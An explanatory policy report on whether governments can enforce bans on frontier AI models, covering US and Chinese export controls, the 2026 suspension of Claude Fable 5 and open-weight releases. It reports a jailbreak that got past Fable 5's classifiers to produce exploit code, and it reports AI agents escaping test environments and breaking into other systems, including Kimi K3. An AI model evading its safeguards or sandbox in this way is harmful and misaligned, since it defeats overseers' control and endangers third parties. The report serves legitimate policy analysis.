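# Whether bans on AI models can still be enforced when the models are far more capable than today's

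## What a ban on an AI model forbids

A ban on an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a legal rule that forbids some or all people to make, share, keep or run a particular AI program, or any program that fits a description. So far, governments have written such rules mainly as export controls, which restrict what leaves a country. In January 2025 the United States introduced a licence requirement for sending its most advanced models abroad, then withdrew it within months. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed the developer Anthropic to restrict access to its product Fable 5. In October 2026 China proposed export licences for its own leading models.

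People disagree about whether any state can enforce a ban on an AI model for long. A finished model is a computer file, and anyone who has it can copy it. But making one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which a state can try to count and guard. Much of the disagreement depends on which act a ban forbids and how it describes the model.

### From training to use

Imagine a company that builds a model called Heron. Its engineers first design an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. At this stage Heron produces gibberish. The company then trains it. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published by the US export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes training as feeding large quantities of data through the model while an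 optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve later outputs. These numbers are the model's weights. The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes them as what the model has learned and what determines its behaviour.

When training ends, the company saves the weights in a file. If Heron has one trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is two terabytes and fits on a portable disk. BIS treats the weights as the part worth guarding because outsiders can often read about an architecture or reverse-engineer it, but would need a new training run to produce new weights.

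Regulators measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, called FLOP. The BIS rule includes a way to count them. Passing one piece of data forward through a simple model with N weights takes 2N operations, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND. If Heron has 1 trillion weights and learns from 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words), the total is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

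Running the finished model is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass. Heron uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to generate an answer of a thousand tokens, and its training takes sixty billion times as much. An inspector who wants to stop training can look for a few very large sites, but a single user can run inference on a much smaller installation, which is easier to hide.

The company can now keep the file on its own servers and let customers use Heron through a website or an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from other software. Heron is then a hosted model. Or the company can post the file for anyone to download, which makes Heron an open-weight model. People who download it can run it on their own machines and adapt it. BIS adds that anyone who has the weights can more easily remove the developers' safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons.

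Heron can also change after release. Fine-tuning trains it further at a small fraction of the original cost, for instance to make it better at law or to remove its refusals. Compression makes it cheaper to run. The most common kind, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits, and going from sixteen bits to four would shrink Heron's file to half a terabyte. Distillation, which doesn't require Heron's weights, produces a different model. Someone collects many of Heron's answers and trains a new, usually smaller model on them, so that it gains some of the same abilities.

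### Who has to obey

A ban on training applies to the developer and, in practice, to whoever rents out the chips. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the BIS rule, includes a warning to cloud companies. A company that helped a customer from outside a list of partner countries train a model above the rule's threshold was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export it. Few organisations can train a model like Heron, so the state has few to check, and it can act before any model file exists.

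A ban on publishing a model's weights applies to whoever holds them, normally the developer, and perhaps to the websites that distribute them. Such a ban has to prevent the first leak. BIS warned that if somebody diverted a set of weights even once, it would be difficult to stop them from spreading further.

Hosting is the easiest act to stop late, because the company that runs the servers can refuse requests from the day an order arrives. The order about Fable 5 applied to this kind of access, but export controls on weights often don't cover it. BIS imposed no new restrictions on access through APIs, and the Chinese ministry of commerce has taken a similar position on its own draft. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the ministry sees the controls on large models as covering the installation of a restricted model abroad, but not API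 calls, apps, web services or lightweight versions on users' own devices. If Heron were Chinese, its maker would need a licence to put the weights on a customer's server in Brazil, but not to answer that customer's questions from a server in China. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm JT&N, focuses on how the same model can be taken abroad in several ways, each with a different legal result.

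Rules on selling a technology can also cover licences and company takeovers. The interim registration duty in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the ministry's announcement of the draft, applies when someone transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party take over its owner. ChinaTalk (2026) connects the takeover clause with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and was sold to Meta before the Chinese authorities reversed the sale.

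A ban on possession binds everyone who has a copy, including people who downloaded it lawfully, and a ban on use binds everyone who runs the model or sends it a request. For a popular open-weight model, that could be a very large number of people in many countries, most of them unknown to the authorities. Neither the US rule nor the Chinese draft goes this far. Shivam points out that the Chinese proposal does not by itself oblige developers to stop using models they have already downloaded.

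### How a rule can name the model

The simplest way to specify what a ban covers is to name the developer or the product, as the US government did with Fable 5. This requires no measurement and avoids banning unrelated models by accident. However, the company can avoid the ban by renaming the product, unless the order also covers successors and modified versions.

A rule can also ban one exact file. Software can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and a download site can then block every upload that has the same hash as the banned file. Identical copies always match, but changing even one of the model's weights changes the hash.

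Most recent rules define a class of models, usually by the amount of computation used to train them. The most detailed attempt is ECCN 4E091, an entry that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to the list of controlled exports in January 2025. It covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS used computation as a proxy for capability because more computation goes with better performance for a given architecture, and because developers set a computing budget before they start training. It did not control weaker models because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign suppliers offered similar ones. Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights to any destination, and BIS would refuse applications by default. Companies from the United States and eighteen partners could use an exception if they met security conditions. The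 entry also covered foreign models trained on advanced chips subject to US controls.

California's definition of a frontier model, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, uses the same threshold of more than 10^26 operations. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) count towards the total.

ECCN 4E091 exempted published weights. US export law generally does not cover published technology, as National Law Review explains, but BIS also defended the exemption on its merits. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open publication, for safety researchers and small firms among others, outweighed the risks for now. The archived text also says that the security guidelines for data centres should not be read as barring intentional publication. Heron's developer would therefore have needed a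 licence to send the weights to a single foreign customer, but not to post them for the whole world.

The exemption also covered models that other people derived from published ones. A derived model stayed exempt unless its makers added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25 per cent of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. The benchmark was the computation needed, with the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on widely used tests. Unpublished models below the benchmark were exempt too. If someone had published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, unpublished models up to that size, including Heron, would have become exempt, and fine-tuners of open models could have added 7.5 × 10^25 operations. The benchmark could only rise, because BIS specified that better algorithms should not lower it. This was a sensible way to avoid controlling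 what anyone could download, but it also meant that the scope of the rule would depend on how capable a model anyone chose to publish.

According to ChinaTalk, the rule was rescinded in May 2025, the month exporters were due to start complying, and AGORA lists it as defunct. 4E091 is therefore a useful example of how to draft a definition, but it provides almost no evidence about how to enforce one.

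China's draft of 16 October 2026 adds size and rank. According to both ChinaTalk and JT&N, a large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model meets any one of these criteria:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights);
- the model performs at a "global leading" level, which ChinaTalk reports as a place in the world top ten.

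"Core technology" includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for faster training and inference. The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rule becomes final. The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

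The parameter and FLOP criteria cover different models. ChinaTalk, drawing on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, and found no released Chinese model above the threshold as of 20 October 2026. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, nevertheless exceed two trillion parameters. The criteria differ largely because of a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any given token. A version of Heron with three trillion weights, of which 100 billion are active at a time, would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the same data, which is a tenth of the original's training computation for three times the weights. A limit on parameters would cover this version but not the original, while a limit on FLOP would cover only the original. A ban that applied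 to models over either limit would cover both, although a developer could still stay under the parameter limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

The ranking criterion is vaguer because the draft doesn't name the mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms it refers to, and ChinaTalk observes that their lists often disagree. A model might meet the criterion by placing in the top ten on one measure, such as safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives.

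The remaining option is tested capability, where a rule names the ability that worries the regulator. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists several such entries in the Chinese draft. One would prohibit the export of software that generates malicious code and disguises it from detection, if the software meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software, JT&N mentions success rates and task length as indicators. A capability rule comes closest to the purpose of a ban, but it also takes the most work to apply, because somebody has to run the test and the score depends on the tester's tools and effort.

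The draft also identifies models by their training data. It would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Subject to further conditions, it exempts models where such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. An inspector would have trouble working out that percentage from the model's weights and would need the developer's records.

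### Which names survive a change to the model

The table applies each method to a changed Heron. It assumes that the regulator knows the facts, though finding them out is often harder than applying the method.

| How the rule names Heron | After fine-tuning | After compression | After distillation into a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or product name | Fits if the rule covers modified versions | Fits if the rule covers modified versions | Does not fit |
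| Exact file | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Training computation | Fits, since the total only grows | Fits, since the past total stays the same | Fits only if the rule adds Heron's own computation |
| Number of weights | Normally fits | Fits if only the digits shrink; may fail if someone removes weights | Usually does not fit, because the new model is smaller |
| World rank | Depends on a new ranking | Depends on a new ranking | Fits only if the new model ranks highly itself |
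| Tested capability | Fits while the ability remains | Fits while the ability remains | Fits if the ability carried over |

Distillation is the hardest case, and BIS tried to address it. For example, training a new model with 100 billion weights on one trillion tokens of Heron's answers takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 4E091 threshold. But if more than ten per cent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the rule required its maker to add the operations that produced the data, here about 2 × 10^24. If the source model's weights were unpublished, the maker also had to add the operations used to train it, here 1.2 × 10^26. The total is roughly 1.23 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, so the new model needs a licence.

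This works in principle, but it fails if Heron is an open-weight model or if somebody publishes the answers first, because the extra count applied only to unpublished data. It also depends on the maker keeping honest records of where the training data came from.

BIS had less difficulty with fine-tuning and quantization. Compute used for fine-tuning counts toward the total, and the archived text explicitly keeps foreign-made models under control after either technique has been applied.

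A description can also fit models that nobody meant to ban. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider*, a law firm's guide to the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, gives the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models but does not count as one because it cannot generate text, speech, images or video. ECCN 4E091 had no test of what a model does, so on its face an unpublished weather model above 10^26 operations would have needed an export licence.

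A threshold based on size has a similar problem and becomes outdated faster. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters* reproduces the EU legislators' view that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, shows significant generality. China's draft starts at two trillion parameters, two thousand times as many. A threshold based on the number of requests could cover a model only because it is popular. Even tests of capability can cover the wrong systems. The Chinese draft would restrict deepfake detectors with at least 98 per cent accuracy and recall (the share of fakes they find), although these are mostly defensive tools.

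As training methods improve, a fixed computation threshold will miss capable models while still catching large, harmless ones. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that legal definitions based on computation may not last, because developers have already built sophisticated models with less computation than earlier ones needed. A rule that covers the ten best models does not become outdated in this way, but it always covers only ten. If the whole field improves a hundredfold, the eleventh-best model escapes the rule even though it may surpass every model that existed when the rule was written.

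### What would count as success

Models are growing quickly, at least in size, which is easier to measure than ability. BIS wrote in early 2025 that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models by several multiples each year. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba already had a model with more than two trillion parameters on the market when it announced plans in September 2026 for models with five to ten trillion. Here, a "vastly more capable" model is one that developers using the methods of late 2026 could match only with at least a hundred times the computation of that year's largest training runs. The model's own developer may have used more chips or better methods.

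Whether a ban on such a model works depends on what counts as success. The strictest test is removal, which means that nobody can run the model after the ban. A company that holds the only copy can ensure this, but once strangers have the file, a government can hardly verify that nobody can run the model, let alone ensure it.

A looser test is whether fewer people use the model than would have without the ban. If Heron's weights are already public, a ban may still lead cloud companies to stop offering it and employers to forbid it. Far fewer people may then use it, even though thousands of copies survive.

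A third possible goal of a ban is delay. BIS explicitly wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the most advanced weights spread. It set chip allowances for approved data-centre operators outside the partner countries so that their computing clusters would stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models. A ban achieves this goal if people get the capability later than they would have without the ban and someone uses the extra time.

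Finally, a ban may deter people who could get hold of Heron from using it, because they fear a fine, a prison sentence or the loss of a licence. Deterrence works best on organisations with something to lose, which are not necessarily the users a government worries about most.

The same ban can pass one test and fail another, and the choice of test matters more as models improve. Cutting a model's users by 95 per cent achieves a lot if harm grows with the number of users, but it may achieve very little if a single user could do catastrophic damage. BIS has already applied the second line of reasoning to models trained with 10^26 operations, describing the potential risks from even one case of diversion as extreme.

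## Switching off a model that runs on its provider's servers

A government can stop people from using a hosted model by ordering the provider to stop serving them. The order that the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026 covered only foreigners, but in practice it cut off every customer in the world from Claude Fable 5 for about eighteen days.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

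On 9 June, Anthropic released two models, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers (smaller AI systems) that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

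Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

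Americans could still lawfully use both models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone that evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests how hard it would have been to separate users by nationality. Many requests came from sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents that other companies had connected to the models, and a foreign employee might have been behind any of them. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

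The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had found. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and repair it.

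Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported, not what a better jailbreak might have released. Still, this evidence is more specific than anything the government offered. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He referred the committee to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, for the evaluation itself. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have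 since tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

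By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It had also promised to give the government early access to future models for testing, warn it promptly of serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for joint research. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports users' complaints that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

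### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about goods that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in the world.

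A more basic difficulty is that the weights never left Anthropic's servers. When an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to repair a program, her request travels to a server and text comes back. US law treats sending a controlled item abroad as an export, and also releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which it calls a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases no controlled technology, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export.

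The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model is equivalent to its release, since a rival can distill the model by collecting enough answers to train an imitation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing human-readable source code from object code, the form of a program a computer executes. Engineers can do this, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't count as release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

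Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests instead that a working exploit might itself be controlled technology, whether a person or a model wrote it. Export law defines technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and the control list includes some equipment and software for cyberattacks. This seems the better argument, and it would become stronger with more capable models because more of their answers would meet the definition. But it supports a ban only on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

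No court settled the matter during the suspension. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to set aside. Congress has not settled it either. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology, but the bill had not become law by November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

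BIS went ahead that month with a rule on renting out chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the same rule formally deleted ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, which BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025. The United States therefore ended 2026 without a dedicated export entry for weights, though it had required a licence for a model's answers that summer.

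Although the legal case for the order was weak and Anthropic thought the order was mistaken, the company obeyed it within hours. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock-market listing, and a company in that position will rarely risk criminal penalties to test a legal theory about object code. Doubts about the legality of such a ban are more likely to affect how long it lasts than whether it takes effect.

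### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a written power for the same purpose in Article 93 of its AI Act. The European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission, may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act's preamble also gives providers procedural rights (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*), which Anthropic did not have when Lutnick's letter arrived. The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

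Commission officials have mentioned the power in public but do not appear to have used it. They raised it in response to a series of incidents in which AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

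The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that investigations were also possible. She also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

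It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it doesn't. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act only after a model had escaped.

### How users responded when Italy blocked ChatGPT

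Withdrawing a model from the European market would leave it running for users elsewhere. Something similar happened in the spring of 2023, when the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effects in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change elsewhere, so that anything affecting all of Europe would cancel out. Output in Italy fell by around 50 per cent over the first two business days and then recovered.

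To find out whether Italians were bypassing the ban, they used daily data on Google searches and on the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match its pattern before the ban, and found a significant rise in the use of bypass tools.

The 50 per cent figure deserves some caution because the researchers could not observe which programmers had been using ChatGPT, and the recovery might mean either that people had regained access or that they had returned to their old working habits. A later analysis by the same pair, with more than 36,000 GitHub users, had more mixed results. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The evidence on circumvention matters more here. People could evade the Italian block by appearing to be outside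 Italy, because ChatGPT was still running. This would not have worked in June 2026, because Anthropic had stopped serving Fable 5 everywhere.

### The conditions for a switch-off, and how capability affects them

Switching off a hosted model works if one operator controls the model, its servers are within the government's reach, nobody else has the weights, and users cannot get an equally good model from another country.

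Fable 5 met the condition of having a single operator, even though customers could also reach it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Larger models would probably meet it too, because few companies can afford the hardware to serve them to the public. But the operator may still be able to use a model that its customers cannot. Lutnick's letter did not stop Anthropic's American employees from running the models, and a withdrawal from the EU market would not stop a developer from using its model internally. If a model can speed up its developer's own research or escape from a test, some of the danger remains even when no customer can use it.

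A government's power to have a hosted model switched off depends on where the company and its servers are. The United States could threaten Anthropic's executives with prosecution, whereas the EU can threaten an American company with fines and the loss of its European sales. Neither has much power over a Chinese company that serves its customers from China. Greater capability probably makes enforcement across borders harder, because a government whose companies run the best model in the world has little reason to switch it off at a rival's request.

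Switching off a model through its provider works fully only if the weights have stayed secret, and this is the condition most likely to fail without warning. If the weights have been stolen, an order to the provider turns off only the provider's copy, and the others can keep running. More capable models are also more attractive targets for theft.

The Fable episode is ambiguous evidence on whether a shutdown drives users to substitutes. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, and that the Japanese company Sakana AI promoted Fugu Ultra as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls. They see these releases as responses to the order and conclude that denying American models to foreigners drives them to other suppliers. But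 training a large model takes much longer than a day, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready. The order could have affected the model's timing and marketing, but hardly its existence. The announcements also don't prove that either model was as good as Fable 5.

If Anthropic's tests are right, foreigners lost very little of the ability that worried the government, because they could get it from Kimi K2.7. A far more capable model would have no substitute until rivals caught up, so a ban could withhold something important until then.

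The same lead would make the ban more disruptive. Steptoe, another law firm, cites an open letter in which security experts led by Alex Stamos complained that the June order had taken the best models away from defenders. A hospital or bank that depended on a far better model would lose more than Fable's customers did, so officials would hesitate longer before ordering a ban.

Governments would also have less time to decide. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the letter arrived. That was soon enough for a model whose reported misuse involved only minor vulnerabilities, but three days might be far too long for a model that could help one person cause a catastrophe. A government would need the power to keep such a model off the market until somebody had tested it.

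### The dispute over a power to block deployment

Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power a few days before the order. Rozenshtein quotes his argument that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if third-party assessment shows unacceptable risks. The reasoning is that the company that profits from a release should not be the only judge of its safety, and that harm to outsiders may be impossible to repair. The June order itself also had support in Congress. Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning.

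Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the June order offered little. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. This does not prove that the motive was political, but the procedure gave outsiders no way to rule that out.

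Four House members from both parties raised the problem with Lutnick in a letter dated 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) contains their twelve questions, including whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, what criteria would end the restriction, and who would decide. Legislators writing a law on blocking deployment would have to answer much the same questions in advance.

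Kessler doubts that more regulation means more security. He prefers the arrangement in an executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but he reminded the committee that BIS can restrict the models of developers who decline, and said the industry had now learned this. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. The United States therefore already has something close to a power to block deployment, with no published criteria or route of appeal.

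China has a formal version, a mandatory security assessment and filing. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export bans on models but favour domestic rules, report that more than 700 large models had passed through it by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that officials can review models before release without halting an industry. It is weaker evidence that they would recognise a dangerous capability, since the Chinese reviews also cover political content.

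The main argument for a private letter is speed. A statute could keep that speed by letting an official suspend a model immediately and then requiring written evidence within days, which a judge or an independent panel would examine. The standard of evidence is harder to settle. Anthropic proposes to score a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion.

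Anthropic objected in June that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model, because the same standard would stop nearly every new model release. This is a strong objection for the models of 2026, but it weakens as models improve, because even a narrow jailbreak of a vastly more capable model could let an attacker do far more than any existing tool allows. Anthropic also says that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. If both points hold, a regulator applying a consistent standard might have to restrict a model that capable to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

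## Banning weights that anyone can download

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and let anyone download its weights. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that K3 broke out of a test environment belonging to the UK government's AI Security Institute. It did not then attack other companies' websites, but the researchers said the test showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls. The provider of a hosted model could respond to such a finding by suspending the model, as Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Moonshot has since reduced the offensive abilities of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this does not change the copies of K3 that people already have.

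A government that wanted to ban K3 now would have to deal with the websites that distribute it, the cloud companies that run it for customers, the businesses and public agencies that use it, and the private owners of copies. How effectively it could enforce the ban depends partly on how easy the file is to copy and run.

### What it takes to run a leading open model

K3 has at least two trillion weights, according to The Straits Times. Stored at four bits each, two trillion weights take up one terabyte. Anyone with a gigabit connection can download that much data in a little over two hours and keep it on a portable drive.

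Running the model takes more equipment, because a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of it, so the weights alone would fill thirteen chips. In practice an operator would use two servers with eight chips each. Buying both costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but at two to three dollars per chip per hour, a common price in 2025, an operator could rent them for less than fifty dollars an hour.

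A single user can run a model on cheaper hardware if it is a mixture of experts. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B among the four Chinese models with more than two trillion weights. By Alibaba's naming convention, this model has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion of them for each token. At four bits per weight, a computer has to store 1.2 terabytes but reads only about 48 gigabytes per token. A server with ordinary memory that reads 500 gigabytes a second could therefore generate at most about ten tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, so it would be enough for one person, but it would be far too slow for a company with thousands of customers.

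The hardware requirement can also fall. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At four bits per weight, GLM-5.4 would fit into the memory of five H100s.

### Stopping a release

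Before a release, the developer normally has the only copies, so a government has to persuade or compel only one company. China is now setting up a system to do this. Its proposal to require export licences for the largest and best models was still a draft in early December, but exporters have had to register their exports since 16 October. According to ChinaTalk, this duty covers exports already under way, and no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such an interim system. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open publication, where there is no customer to sign one.

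So far the authorities seem to be using the system lightly. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The account announced on 22 October that both developers had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company had confirmed this. If it is true, two leading developers completed the process within six days. The Straits Times also reports that the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports of open-source AI. For now, Beijing is mainly collecting information about releases while preparing a power to refuse them.

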